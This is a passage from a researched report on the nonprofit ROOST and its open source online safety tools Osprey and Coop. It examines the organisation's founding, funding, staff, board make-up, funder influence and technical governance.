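# ROOST: Leadership, Staff and Governance

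## What is ROOST, and who founded and funded it?

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a US nonprofit that makes free software for finding and handling abuse online. It launched in Paris on 10 February 2025, with backing from technology companies, foundations and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The software is for people who do trust and safety work, which means protecting an online service's users from abuse, fraud and illegal content. They range from whole departments at large social networks to single volunteers on small forums.

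ROOST releases its software as open source: anyone may read the code, use it, change it and pass it on under a public licence. A platform can run the tools on its own servers, and it writes its own rules about what users may post. As of November 2026 the work has three main parts:

- Osprey is a rules engine for detecting and investigating abuse in real time.
- Coop is a console where moderators review reported content and act on it.
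- The ROOST Model Community is a programme for sharing AI safety models that ROOST's partners have made.

On its home page, *Safety for Everyone*, ROOST names the social network Bluesky, the chat service Discord and the messaging network Matrix as users of Osprey.

### Why small platforms lacked shared tools

In 2018 Twitter bought Smyte, a startup that scanned other companies' platforms for spam, harassment and similar abuse, and cut off Smyte's customers 30 minutes after announcing the deal. Discord, one of those customers, had to build its own safety systems from scratch. Clint Smith, Discord's chief legal officer, told Casey Newton for Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025) that Snap, Reddit and others had already built much the same systems privately. Juliet Shen, now ROOST's head of product, told Newton that most of the engineers and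 product managers the founders interviewed were frustrated at having to rebuild the same tools when they changed jobs.

A few shared tools already existed, including Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which helps platforms identify child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and a Meta program for spotting copies of posts that break a platform's rules. But a detection tool alone is of little use to a small team, and CSAM is the clearest example. Hash matching compares an upload with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, while a classifier estimates how likely it is that an uncatalogued image shows abuse. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes hash matching as poorly documented and hard to access, and classifiers as often too expensive. A team that obtains either one still needs trained reviewers, a record of each decision, and a working way to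 report CSAM to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports.

ROOST has an interest in describing the problem this way because it offers Coop as the solution. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, gave a similar account of the costs, but it is also a ROOST partner. In *CDT Celebrates the Launch of the Open Source Tooling Initiative ROOST*, Givens, Ruane and Bhatia said the costs fell hardest on small, nonprofit and decentralised platforms. Discord's experience is probably stronger evidence, because Discord could afford engineers and still lost its tools in half an hour.

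Each platform also tends to spend too little on safety tools, because it pays their full cost but bears only part of the harm that abuse does to people. *Scaling Trust on the Web* (2023), from an Atlantic Council task force, called this "essentially a market failure" and said that openly available tools would spare each service from building its own from scratch.

Newton cites cybersecurity as a precedent for a solution. In the 1980s and early 1990s, most companies wrote their own security software. Many later came to rely on open source programs such as Snort, which detects network intrusions, and OpenSSL, which encrypts data in transit. Attackers can read open source code, but so can the people who find and fix its flaws, and Newton thinks this tradeoff has mostly made users safer. Platforms that use open source safety tools can also keep their own rules private, so a spammer who studies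 Osprey's code doesn't learn what a given platform is looking for.

OpenSSL is a warning as well as a precedent, because a handful of people maintained it on very little money. In 2014 a flaw in it, Heartbleed, left a large share of the web's encrypted sites open to attack. The Atlantic Council task force saw a similar weakness in open safety tools, which need constant maintenance as threats change. It proposed an institutional hub to support smaller companies. On this argument, maintaining code costs more than publishing it, and that work needs funding.

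### From a Columbia project to a nonprofit

Camille François, ROOST's founding president, was a founding member of that task force. Techdirt's article *To Foster Competition In Social Media, Invest In Open Source Trust And Safety Tools* drew on the task force's work and made the proposal more specific. It called for a new organisation, much like ROOST, to look after open source safety tools and the community around them, funded jointly by philanthropy and companies.

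The next step was the Trust and Safety Tooling Consortium, a research project at the Institute of Global Politics, part of Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA). François, who taught at SIPA, and the school's dean, Keren Yarhi-Milo, announced it in February 2024. (Columbia SIPA (2024) posted the news on 16 February under a dateline of 21 February.) The consortium was meant to survey existing open source tools and find out what platforms and users needed.

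The consortium's funding came from the Future of Online Trust & Safety Fund, a pooled charitable fund, and was separate from the money ROOST later raised. Google and Discord were contributing to the fund at the time, as were three philanthropic organizations, the Hewlett Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Google, Discord and the McGovern Foundation later became founding partners of ROOST. Hewlett and Omidyar are not listed among them.

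Early on, the Trust & Safety Tooling Consortium wrote that it envisioned a new nonprofit, the "T&S Tooling Hub", to distribute open source tools suited to smaller companies. By September 2024 a core group was presenting the case in public. The programme for Stanford Law School's *Stronger Together* (2024), a one-hour workshop, lists five facilitators: François, Shen, Eli Sugarman, Dave Willner and Rama Elluru. Elluru came from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy organisation that Schmidt chairs.

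François gave the fullest account of who did what in *Launching ROOST*, a letter from just after the launch, and wrote that the launch would not have been possible without Sugarman and Shen. Shen had helped to incubate the project within the consortium, according to ROOST's *Meet Our Team*, and became the first head of product. Sugarman, a trust and safety specialist, became vice-chair of the board. A founding partner recalled in Project Liberty's *Introducing ROOST, a suite of open source tools to advance online safety* (2025) that Sugarman had been arguing for open source safety tools before ROOST existed. His part in the consortium's daily work is less clear from the public record than Shen's.

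François also thanks several advisers in the letter. Chris DiBona, who formerly ran Google's open source office, advised on technical matters and was to co-chair a technical advisory committee with Roblox, the games platform. She credits four others with guidance and early belief in the project: Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI; Yoel Roth, who had held the same post at Twitter and was by then at Match Group; John Redgrave, a former safety executive at Discord; and Kat Duffy, who had directed the Atlantic Council task force. Schmidt's side supplied labour as well as money, with Mark Greaves and his team working with the Columbia group to turn an exploratory project into a nonprofit within a few months.

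ROOST then launched at the AI Action Summit, an intergovernmental meeting that France hosted in February 2025. François thanked President Emmanuel Macron and his team for making ROOST a key outcome of the summit. One of the summit envoys she thanked, Martin Tisné, also represented AI Collaborative, a founding partner of ROOST. A week later, Columbia SIPA (2025) announced that ROOST would operate as an independent nonprofit while continuing to collaborate closely with the university, where François kept a professorship.

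### The money and the partners

ROOST's launch release, *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025), reported that the organisation had raised more than $27 million for its first four years. That is a little under $7 million a year. Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025) carried the same figure that day. François's letter puts the initial funding at $28 million, and Columbia's announcement of 17 February puts it at over $28 million. These figures don't necessarily conflict, since $28 million is more than $27 million, and rounding or a late gift could account for the difference. None of the three accounts explains the difference or separates money received from money promised.

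The launch release names nine founding partners:

- four companies: Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox;
- four philanthropic organisations: the John S. and James L. Knight Foundation, AI Collaborative, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Project Liberty Institute;
- one individual, Eric Schmidt.

It is unclear which person or body made the Schmidt gift. François's letter thanks "Schmidt Entities", while ROOST's home page shows the Special Competitive Studies Project where one would expect Schmidt's name.

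Founding partners may give money, tools or expertise, and ROOST has not published a breakdown, so the amount of cash each one gave is unknown. The known in-kind contributions include an open model from Roblox for detecting abuse in voice chat. Google's CSAM detection service connects to Coop, and in November 2026 OpenAI also connected a new CSAM classifier that is free to organisations it approves.

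In her letter of February 2025, François also lists a wider group of launch partners: Columbia's institute, Mozilla, the AI & Society Institute in Paris, Bluesky, CDT, the Christchurch Call Foundation, Cinder (a commercial safety vendor), Common Crawl, the Matrix Foundation, Hugging Face, the Tech Coalition, the Rescue Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Wikimedia, GitHub, Microsoft, Zoom, Match Group and HydroX AI. She credits them with expertise, joint development and public support, but distinguishes them from the founding partners, "without whom this organization could not have hatched". ROOST's home page lists both groups under one heading, so a reader could easily mistake Microsoft or Zoom for an original funder. Newton noted that Meta, Reddit and Snap were missing at the launch.

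Only one individual contribution to ROOST appears to be public. In December 2024 the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (2024) listed a $1,000,000 grant to the "Trust & Safety Tooling Hub" to deliver open source safety tools to companies of all sizes. The recipient was almost certainly ROOST, which had not yet launched. The name and purpose match those of the nonprofit that the Columbia consortium was planning, and McGovern appeared among ROOST's founding partners eight weeks later. If the grant counts towards the launch total, it makes up less than 4 percent of it, and there appears to be no public record of how much each of the other backers gave towards the remaining $26 million or so.

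There is little sign of later grants. The headlines on ROOST's blog up to November 2026 announce models, software releases, partnerships and new directors, but no new funding. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *As the World Races to Accelerate AI* lists 149 grants for 2025, but includes neither ROOST nor the Tooling Hub. The first grant may simply have covered several years, and other funders may have given money without a press release.

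In July 2025 ROOST bought the technology of Cove, the startup product that became Coop. In *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026), ROOST thanks "the philanthropic donors who funded the acquisition", but does not name them, give the price, or say whether the money was part of the original $27 million or additional to it.

### What charitable status means for control

ROOST calls itself a 501(c)(3) nonprofit on its *Careers* page and a 501(c)(3) public charity in its website footer. Section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code exempts charitable, educational and similar organisations from federal income tax, and their donors can generally deduct what they give. A public charity differs from a private foundation, which is usually funded by one family or company.

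In exchange for the tax exemption, a charity may not pass its earnings to insiders. It has no shares, so nobody can own it, and Google could not buy ROOST as Twitter bought Smyte. If a charity closes, its remaining assets must go to another charitable or public purpose. It can still sell assets for a fair price, but a sale would not cancel the licences under which other people use the code ROOST has already released as open source.

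A charity's board normally has authority over it. The directors' duties come mainly from the nonprofit law of the state where the charity is incorporated. The two most important are the duty of care, which requires directors to inform themselves and act with reasonable prudence, and the duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the charity's interests ahead of their own and their employer's. State attorneys general can sue directors who breach their duties.

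A donor, by contrast, does not get a vote just by giving, though a charity's bylaws can create voting members or let a particular funder appoint a director. A funder can also attach conditions to a grant, or pay it in instalments that it can stop. The charity's tax status therefore prevents funders from owning it, but they can still have considerable influence.

François made a related point at the launch, writing that ROOST "is not a corporate membership organization". One such organization is the Linux Foundation, which supports the Linux operating system and many other open source projects. It is a trade association under a different paragraph of the tax code, 501(c)(6), and companies in its most expensive membership tier appoint directors to its board. Donating to ROOST does not give its founding partners that right. Discord's chief legal officer, Clint Smith, nonetheless chaired ROOST's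 board on launch day, but the duty of loyalty requires him to put ROOST ahead of Discord when acting on ROOST's business.

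## Who runs ROOST from day to day?

Camille François runs ROOST as its president, with Anne Bertucio in charge of operations and Juliet Shen in charge of products. Most of the public evidence about them and their colleagues comes from ROOST's own staff pages and job adverts. ROOST listed five staff in June 2026 and at least seven on 6 November 2026.

| Person | June 2026 | 6 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
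| Camille François | President | President |
| Anne Bertucio | COO | COO |
| Juliet Shen | Head of Product | Head of Product |
| Vinay Rao | CTO | Unconfirmed (see below) |
| Cassidy James Blaede | OSS Community Manager | OSS Community Manager |
| Jeremie Ponak | – | Special Projects |
| Mariana Valle | – | Marketing Manager |
| Selena Lustig | – | Product Manager |

### Camille François, president

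François is also ROOST's chief executive. ROOST's June 2026 staff list calls her president, and its list of directors from the same month calls her "President and CEO". ROOST has published a long account of her career but no description of the president's duties. A chief executive normally answers to the board for the whole organisation. Her launch letter suggests that much of her early work was recruiting funders and partners.

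Her earlier jobs mostly involved detecting abuse and manipulation online. She was chief innovation officer at Graphika, a company that analyses influence campaigns on social networks, and a principal researcher at Google. At Niantic, the games company behind Pokémon Go, she was senior director for trust and safety, according to her biography at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. She also investigated information operations for the US Senate's intelligence committee, and led a French government inquiry into immersive technologies such as virtual reality.

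She remains a professor of practice at Columbia, where ROOST began as a research project. (Tech Policy Press' *Camille François* lists her as an assistant professor of practice.) It is unclear how she divides her time between the university and ROOST.

François's public case for open safety tools is mainly about access. In Columbia SIPA's *ROOST Announces Coop and Osprey*, a July 2025 release, she said that "everyone deserves affordable, transparent and open safety tools", from small nonprofits to the largest platforms. Shen quoted a shorter version in Off Protocol's *Policy Without Tools Is Just Poetry*, a June 2026 interview. The interview's title is also a line of François's. A rule against grooming, for example, protects nobody if the platform cannot find the messages, review them and act.

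Shen added that open tools help policymakers see what platforms are technically able to do. This seems right up to a point, but platforms can keep their own rules private.

### Operations, products and contributors

Bertucio became chief operating officer (COO) in July 2025. She came from Google, where she led the Open Source Programs Office, oversaw the release and support of the company's open source projects, and wrote its policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Under such a policy, people who find a security flaw report it privately, giving developers time to fix it before anyone publishes the details. That experience is useful at ROOST, where all the code is public.

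ROOST describes Bertucio's job as leading operations and strategy. When it hired her, ROOST also asked her to find a new way for philanthropies, companies and researchers to build public interest technology together. By July 2026 her job included managing at least the engineers ROOST hoped to hire. In ROOST's *Software Engineer* advert for Osprey and the matching one for Coop, the new recruit reports to the COO and works closely with the head of product.

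Shen is responsible for what the products should do and for getting them built. She started in technology in customer support, according to her personal website, and became Snapchat's first product manager for trust and safety. She later led the trust and safety product team at Grindr, the dating app, and worked at Google on AI that detects abuse in its Workspace office software. At the Tech Coalition, an industry group, she helped launch Project Lantern, through which platforms share warning signs of child abuse with each other.

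For example, ROOST shadowed analysts at Discord and Bluesky before choosing the next set of features for Osprey. Analysts had to submit a code change on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, to update a rule. That slowed down people who understood the abuse but didn't write software. ROOST's roadmap therefore includes a way to edit rules without code and a "shadow mode" for testing a rule before it affects users.

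Shen told Off Protocol that she had watched safety teams check the quality of moderators' decisions for years, and that she was committed to building those checks into Coop. She also wants to include a small Tetris-style game so that moderators can take a break after looking at disturbing material.

Blaede, the community manager, recruits and supports the outside contributors ROOST depends on. He has spent 15 years building communities around open source projects and is secretary of the board of the GNOME Foundation, which supports a widely used Linux desktop. In *I've Joined ROOST*, he argues that organisations shouldn't have to write their own safety tools, just as they don't write their own encryption.

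Blaede does more than his title suggests. Shen said in the June interview that Blaede had helped release a corrected version of Coop late the night before. Blaede and Bertucio also presented ROOST to open source developers at the FOSDEM conference in 2026, in their talk *Stop Reinventing in Isolation*.

### Vinay Rao and the post of CTO

ROOST announced on 17 July 2025 that Rao would be its chief technology officer (CTO), in the same post that introduced Bertucio. Rao had been Head of Safeguards at Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, where he led development of systems to detect and stop misuse of its models. Tech Policy Press' *Vinay Rao* lists earlier safety work at YouTube, Airbnb, Stripe and Google. Before that, he was an engineer and scientist in the semiconductor and oil industries.

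In ROOST's announcement, Rao argued for shared tools by saying that even established companies usually build safety systems under pressure from a recent or imminent risk, with "rarely much time to think deeply and design them". A nonprofit could presumably do that design work before an emergency. Rao also thought the timing was good because AI offers new ways to build safety tools.

As CTO, Rao was to lead ROOST's technical vision in consultation with its partners. By December 2025, ROOST was describing him as leading its software development and co-chairing the Technical Design Committee (TDC), the group of practitioners that guides the technical direction of its projects. According to ROOST's *Staff Software Engineer* advert, which was online in January 2026, the CTO, the TDC and the new engineer were to draw up a ranked list of the tools ROOST would build.

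It is unclear whether Rao is still CTO. The latest firm evidence is ROOST's staff list of June 2026, which lists him fourth, as CTO. He is not among the first seven people on ROOST's list of 6 November. ROOST does not appear to have announced his departure or named a successor.

ROOST's job adverts suggest that the management of its engineers changed in mid-2026. The *Software Engineer or Senior Software Engineer* advert, online in April, has engineers reporting to the CTO, as the January advert did. By July they were to report to Bertucio. Rao may have left or been about to leave, or he may have stayed on and given up managing staff. An account called "vinaysrao1" was still on ROOST's list of people building its projects on 4 December 2026, but this is weak evidence about his job because the list includes many people who have never worked for ROOST.

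### A growing staff, but few signs of engineers

Three people are new on the November list: Ponak, who works on partnerships, technical programmes and funding; Valle, who runs marketing; and Lustig, a product manager. In October, Ponak and people from the company Musubi co-wrote *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026). It introduces PolicyLM, which Musubi had just added to the ROOST Model Community, and explains how to choose AI safety models.

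ROOST still has close ties to Columbia. Ponak and Valle have master's degrees from the school where François teaches, and Shen helped set ROOST up there, so at least four of the seven people have a Columbia connection. Such ties are fairly common in a young organisation that recruits through people it knows, and they are weak evidence of who makes decisions.

ROOST's staff work remotely. According to its July adverts, recruits based in the US will be employed on ROOST's behalf by Global Impact, a US charity that provides administrative services to other nonprofits. The engineers would still report to Bertucio, so the arrangement seems to affect payroll and benefits rather than who directs the work.

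ROOST has been slower to hire engineers. In January 2026 it was looking for its first staff software engineer, a senior post, at $210,000 to $270,000 a year. By April it was advertising several less senior jobs at $160,000 to $240,000 and describing a "growing engineering team". But ROOST wrote in its roadmap that, as of May 2026, it had "not yet hired full-time engineers". The team may have consisted of contractors and part-time staff, or the description may have been optimistic.

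In July ROOST advertised again, this time with separate posts for Osprey and Coop and a maximum salary of $290,000. Each engineer would now be the person who knew the project's code best and gave outside contributors technical guidance. Both *Software Engineer* adverts were still on an Irish job board in September.

There is no clear evidence that ROOST has filled either post since then. None of the seven people at the top of the November list has an engineering title. ROOST offers its projects some engineering help through "staff or contracted engineers", according to its *Project Roles* as it stood on 4 December, but the document gives no numbers.

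Money is probably not the main obstacle. Two engineers on the maximum salary would cost $580,000 a year before benefits, less than a tenth of the annual budget ROOST's launch funding would allow. The changes between adverts suggest ROOST was also working out what kind of engineer it needed.

### Who has written the code?

Much of ROOST's code came from companies that had already built it. Discord donated Osprey, which its engineers had written. Michael Dworsky, Mason Silber and their colleagues built what became Coop at Cove, the startup whose technology ROOST bought. In its review of 2025, ROOST (2025) also reported reviving abandoned projects and building some tools from scratch.

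Coop still needed a lot of work because Cove had run its product as a service, so other organisations couldn't simply install it on their own servers. ROOST spent several months rebuilding it, then released a first version in February 2026 and version 1.0 in June. ROOST has not published how much of this work its staff, contractors and volunteers each did. It thanks more than 50 people for contributing code, documentation, bug reports and reviews to Coop, so the number who wrote code is probably smaller.

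Alex Garnett, who works at Bluesky and interviewed Shen for Off Protocol, objected before the release that Coop needed 20 gigabytes of memory, too much for a small team. Version 1.0 needs about eight, and Garnett estimated that a suitable server would cost around $10 a month. Shen said ROOST had needed to hear the criticism. Contributors sent in a substantial set of code changes for using AI agents with Coop, and in June Shen was asking for opinions on whether to include them in the main project.

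Two of ROOST's own non-engineers appear to be the most active contributors to its projects. ROOST's list of people building the projects had 96 accounts on 4 December 2026. ROOST doesn't explain the order, but it looks like a ranking by number of contributions, with ties in alphabetical order. If so, the top two accounts belong to Blaede, the community manager, and Shen, the head of product. Their contributions may include documentation and project management as well as code. Names further down, such as "dom-notion" and "ludovic-openai", suggest that some other contributors work for companies that use ROOST's tools or fund it.

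## Who sits on the board, and how are funders represented?

ROOST had ten directors in June 2026. Two of them work for founding partners. Clint Smith, who co-chairs the board, is Discord's chief legal officer, and Vincent Courson works on child safety at Google. Several others have looser ties to ROOST's backers. ROOST does not appear to have published its rules for choosing directors, so it is unclear whether Discord or Google has a right to a seat, or whether ROOST chose Smith and Courson for their experience.

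### How the board grew

ROOST launched with Smith as chair and Eli Sugarman as vice-chair. It is unclear who else was on the board then, although ROOST (2025) mentioned its "board and staff" in a June update on its first 100 days.

In *ROOST Welcomes Inaugural Board of Directors to Guide Mission and Long-Term Governance*, a post dated 22 December 2025, François introduced seven more directors: Angela Lungati, Audrey Tang, Jamil Jaffer, Mark Surman, Megan Smith, Niki Christoff and Courson. "Inaugural" is an odd word here, because ROOST had already had a chair for ten months. François didn't mention Clint Smith or Sugarman, but both were co-chairs on ROOST's list of directors in June 2026, so they had probably been on the board all along. François was also on that list.

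| Director, June 2026 | Position ROOST gives | Tie to ROOST's backers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clint Smith (co-chair) | Chief legal officer, Discord | Works for a founding partner |
| Eli Sugarman (co-chair) | Director of special projects, Hewlett Foundation | Hewlett paid into the fund behind the Columbia consortium |
| Camille François | President and CEO, ROOST | Professor at Columbia, where ROOST began |
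| Angela Lungati | Executive director, Ushahidi | None listed |
| Audrey Tang | Taiwan's founding minister of digital affairs | Thanked at the launch alongside Project Liberty Institute's staff |
| Jamil Jaffer | Venture partner, Paladin Capital | None listed |
| Mark Surman | President, Mozilla | Mozilla is a partner, but not a founding one |
| Megan Smith | Former US chief technology officer | Former vice-president at Google |
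| Niki Christoff | Strategic communications leader | None listed |
| Vincent Courson | Child safety leader, Google | Works for a founding partner |

Between June and October 2026, ROOST announced three more directors, including Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who runs the Philippine news site Rappler. If all ten directors from June remain, the board now has thirteen. The summary on ROOST's blog index names only Ressa among the new directors, so the counts of ties below cover only those ten.

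### Which directors have ties to funders?

Employment is the strongest of these ties, because Smith and Courson are paid by companies with a direct interest in what ROOST does. Discord donated Osprey and uses it, and Google's CSAM detection service connects to Coop. If the board had to choose between funding Osprey and funding something else, Smith's employer would have a stake in the decision.

The other two founding companies, OpenAI and Roblox, had no employee on the June list. Neither did the Knight Foundation, the McGovern Foundation or Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project. Founding partners don't seem to get a board seat automatically.

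Tang may be a third director with a close tie to a founding partner. In her launch letter, François thanked Tang first among the people at Project Liberty Institute, a founding partner, and said Tang spoke for ROOST at the Paris summit. ROOST's list of directors gives only Tang's former government post. If Tang still worked for the institute in June 2026, three of the ten directors had jobs with founding partners.

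Megan Smith's time at Google is a weaker tie, since a former employer has no obvious power over her. François's December post mentions that Smith was a vice-president there, but the June list doesn't. Sugarman's current employer, the Hewlett Foundation, is not one of ROOST's founding partners. ROOST describes most directors in a single line, so it could easily have left out any past jobs at funders, including for Sugarman.

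Surman's organisation, Mozilla, makes the Firefox browser and has supported ROOST from the start. ROOST's *Who we work with* lists Mozilla as an ordinary partner, alongside Bluesky, Microsoft and others. François thanked Mozilla for being deeply involved in the work, but there is no public sign that it gave money.

The same partners page also lists Columbia's Institute of Global Politics, originally a launch partner, as a founding partner. Including Columbia would add François, a professor there, to the count. It would also add Ressa, who was due to join the same faculty in July 2024 after a fellowship at the institute, according to Columbia News' *Nobel Laureate Maria Ressa to Join SIPA Faculty*. But Columbia's known contribution was to house the project that became ROOST, so these ties are little help in judging the influence of money.

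Jaffer has a different potential conflict. François describes Jaffer's firm, Paladin Capital, as investing in "trust & safety innovation". ROOST gives away the kind of software that some companies in that market sell, and it has already bought one startup's technology. A company in Paladin's portfolio could lose customers to Coop or hope to sell something to ROOST. There is no public evidence that either has happened, but a director would normally have to declare such an interest.

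### Does the board make ROOST independent?

François wrote in December that the board would "anchor the organization's independence". This needed saying because others had described ROOST as the creation of tech companies. Bloomberg Government called it an initiative from Alphabet (Google's parent company), OpenAI, Roblox and Discord, and Engadget's *Roblox, Discord, OpenAI and Google found new child safety group* credited the same four companies. Even the Christchurch Call, a ROOST partner that works against terrorist content online, wrote that the four had "formed the non-profit". These accounts leave out the work at Columbia, but the companies were involved from the beginning.

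The best evidence for François's claim is that eight of the ten directors were not listed as employees of a founding partner. If the board decides by simple majority, as most boards do, Smith and Courson could not pass or block anything by themselves. Discord also has a smaller formal role than it did at the launch, when its executive was the only chair. Sugarman now shares the post, though ROOST doesn't appear to have explained the change.

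Several directors also have established reputations in public interest technology. Lungati runs Ushahidi, a nonprofit that makes open source software for collecting reports from the public, and Surman has spent much of his career advocating for open source. Their reputations could suffer if ROOST came to serve mainly its corporate backers. All ten directors also owe ROOST a duty of loyalty.

Still, counting votes probably understates the companies' influence. A chair usually sets the agenda and leads the board's review of the chief executive, and one of ROOST's two chairs works for Discord. Directors also know that the launch money was meant to last four years and that upsetting a large backer could make the next round of fundraising harder, so Google and Discord could influence them without giving instructions.

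The board may not be independent of François, whom it is supposed to supervise. Six of the other nine directors appear in her letter of thanks from February 2025: Clint Smith, Sugarman, Courson, Tang, Surman and Megan Smith. So does Ressa, whom she called a "dear colleague". New charities usually recruit directors from among their early supporters, who may work harder for the project. But a board made up largely of such supporters may be slower to challenge the president.

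In the December post, François goes beyond claiming independence and describes ROOST's safety infrastructure as "governed by the trust and safety communities who rely on it". There is little evidence for this. Courson, Sugarman and François have worked in trust and safety, but nobody on the June list represents a small platform, and there is no sign that moderators or outside contributors help to choose directors. The people with the most direct experience of running safety systems tend to work for large companies, which is a fair reason to want some of them on the board, but their presence does not make it representative of everyone who uses the tools.

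Neither ROOST nor its directors appear to have said publicly how they handle conflicts between ROOST's interests and those of a director's employer. François came closest at the launch by saying that ROOST was not a corporate membership organisation. That addresses the charge that companies can buy seats, but it doesn't explain what Smith does when the board discusses Osprey.

### What has ROOST not published?

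As of early December 2026, ROOST does not appear to have published any of the following:

- its bylaws, which would set out how it chooses and removes directors;
- the directors' terms of office;
- its rules on conflicts of interest;
- minutes of board meetings.

*Project Roles*, ROOST's fullest public document on governance, covers its software projects. It states that the board appoints the Technical Design Committee, but not who appoints the board. No public document reserves a board seat for a funder or contributor, though the bylaws or a grant agreement might.

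ROOST's first Form 990, the yearly tax return that US charities must make public, would settle some of these questions, but it does not appear to be online yet. The form lists every director and their pay. Charities must also state on it whether anyone other than the board can appoint directors, whether they have a written conflict-of-interest policy, and whether they keep minutes.

The form also requires the number of independent directors, but that figure may not help much. Under the tax authority's definition, a donor can be an independent director. Directors fail to qualify mainly because the charity pays them or has certain business dealings with them. Smith and Courson could both count as independent on ROOST's return.

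The missing return has probably not been filed yet or not yet appeared online. If ROOST's tax year is the calendar year, its 2025 return was due in May 2026, or in mid-November with the usual extension, and returns often take months to appear online. Once ROOST has filed, it must give a copy to anyone who asks. Charities must also provide, on request, their application for tax exemption and its supporting papers, which often include their bylaws.

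ROOST could easily publish its bylaws and conflict-of-interest policy. It asks contributors to work in the open and records its projects' decisions in public, so the lack of similar documents for the board stands out. ROOST may have thought its directors were so well known that their names were enough to reassure people.

### How do other organisations share out their seats?

Member companies fully control the Tech Coalition, the industry group through which Shen helped launch Project Lantern. Its *Our team* page lists eleven directors, all from member companies. Google's representative is the chair, Amazon's is treasurer and Snap's is secretary. Discord, OpenAI and Roblox also have seats, so together with Google, all four of ROOST's founding companies help run the Tech Coalition.

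That suits an organisation whose main job is to get companies to cooperate. Its directors can commit their employers to sharing warning signs of child abuse, which an outside academic or campaigner could not. The drawback is that nobody on the board comes from outside the industry. ROOST's board is clearly more independent, at least in its membership.

The Rust Foundation is a closer comparison in one respect, because it supports open source software, the programming language Rust. Its board includes both company representatives and people from the project. Under its *Bylaws*, each company in the top membership tier, Platinum, elects one director. Companies in the two cheaper tiers, Gold and Silver, elect up to three more between them. The Rust project elects five. All these directors serve two-year terms.

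An ordinary decision needs a majority of all the directors present, a majority of the company directors and a majority of the project directors. Either group can therefore block a decision, however many companies join. Changing the bylaws, dissolving the foundation, or hiring or firing its executive director requires the votes of two-thirds of each group.

The bylaws also make clear that a company director represents their employer. The director must work for a member company when elected and loses the seat on leaving that job. A Platinum company can remove its own director at any time without giving a reason. At ROOST, outsiders can't tell whether Smith would stay on the board if he left Discord, or whether Discord could send someone else.

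The project directors are there to make sure that Rust's priorities are "adequately represented and advocated for", as the Rust Foundation put it when introducing an earlier group. They are elected by the members of the body that oversees Rust's technical development, not by all contributors. In October 2026, the Rust Foundation (2026) announced two new project directors, Jana Dönszelmann and Nia Deckers, who both work for Hexcat. The bylaws prevent a company from employing two project directors only if it is a corporate member of the foundation, so electing directors does not guarantee a wide range of employers.

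Under Rust's governance, companies can appoint directors and veto decisions, which is more formal power than they are known to have at ROOST. Rust's project leaders also have a veto, but ROOST's contributors have no publicly known equivalent. ROOST could give contributors a formal say without giving companies more power by letting contributors elect one or two directors.

Deciding who gets to vote would be difficult. ROOST's own staff appear to be its most active contributors, so an election could easily give more influence to people who already have it. Seats for small platforms that use Osprey or Coop would probably do more to support François's claim that the people who rely on the tools govern them.

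## Who decides what ROOST builds?

ROOST's staff have probably had the most say so far, although under its published rules, authority is shared more widely. The board appoints the Technical Design Committee (TDC), which guides the overall roadmap. Maintainers run each project and decide which code to accept. Outside contributors can propose changes but have no vote. Companies also influence the tools by supplying code and AI models, which doesn't require a committee seat.

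### The chain of authority

In *Project Roles*, ROOST divides responsibility for its open source projects like this:

| Role | Who chooses them | What they do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TDC | The board | Guides the overall roadmap and breaks ties between maintainers |
| Maintainers | ROOST at first, then the existing maintainers | Plan a project's features and releases, and accept or reject code |
| Contributors | Anyone can become one by making a useful improvement | Propose code, designs, research and other changes |
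| ROOST | – | Controls the code repositories and can replace maintainers |

Maintainers have the most power day to day. Their plans have to fit the TDC's roadmap, but they decide what goes into the software. They can also add other maintainers or name their own replacements. ROOST can step in if a maintainer becomes inactive, leaves or commits misconduct, though it expects to do so very rarely. Long-standing contributors are strong candidates to become maintainers, but they have no right to the role, and there is no election for it.

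These roles belong to individuals rather than their employers, so if a Discord engineer who maintained Osprey changed jobs, Discord would have no automatic claim to the post. The one allowance ROOST makes for partner organisations is that it may give them access to code before it is public.

In *Open by Design*, Bertucio calls this approach "minimum viable governance", a phrase she borrows from the open source advocate Sarah Novotny. ROOST has only as much formal structure as its projects need now, and adds more when the need is clear. That suits projects with a handful of active people, who could otherwise spend much of their time on procedure. But a serious dispute could arise before there is a rule for settling it.

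ROOST's *Platforms & Communication* allows people to discuss a decision anywhere but requires them to post the outcome on GitHub: "If it's not on GitHub, it didn't happen." One participant in ROOST's public roadmap discussion had discussed an idea with Shen in a chat channel called "coop-internal", then posted it publicly on GitHub.

This record doesn't always show whose interests are behind a request. Bertucio tells contributors they can use pseudonyms and never have to name their employer. That is sensible for people who work against organised abuse, but it can make a large company's request look like an individual's.

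### Who is on the TDC?

ROOST introduced the committee on 11 December 2025. In *Introducing ROOST's Roadmap & Inaugural Technical Design Committee*, Shen wrote of "seven individuals" but described eight. She may have excluded Rao because he was ROOST's CTO rather than an outside member, or she may have made a mistake.

| Member | Employer, December 2025 | Employer, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
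| Naren Koneru (co-chair) | Roblox | Roblox |
| Vinay Rao (co-chair) | ROOST | ROOST |
| Hailey Elizabeth | Bluesky | Discord |
| Rebecca Portnoff | Thorn, a child safety nonprofit | Not given |
| Sam Toizer | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Shu Lei | Google, current or recent | Cash App and Afterpay |
| Tim Pepper | Not given | Not given |
| Tom Thorley | GitHub | GitHub |

In December, two of the eight committee members, Koneru at Roblox and Toizer at OpenAI, clearly worked for founding partners. Shu Lei was a third if still at Google then. By June 2026 there were definitely three, because Elizabeth had moved from Bluesky to Discord, which may have gained a voice on the committee simply by hiring a member.

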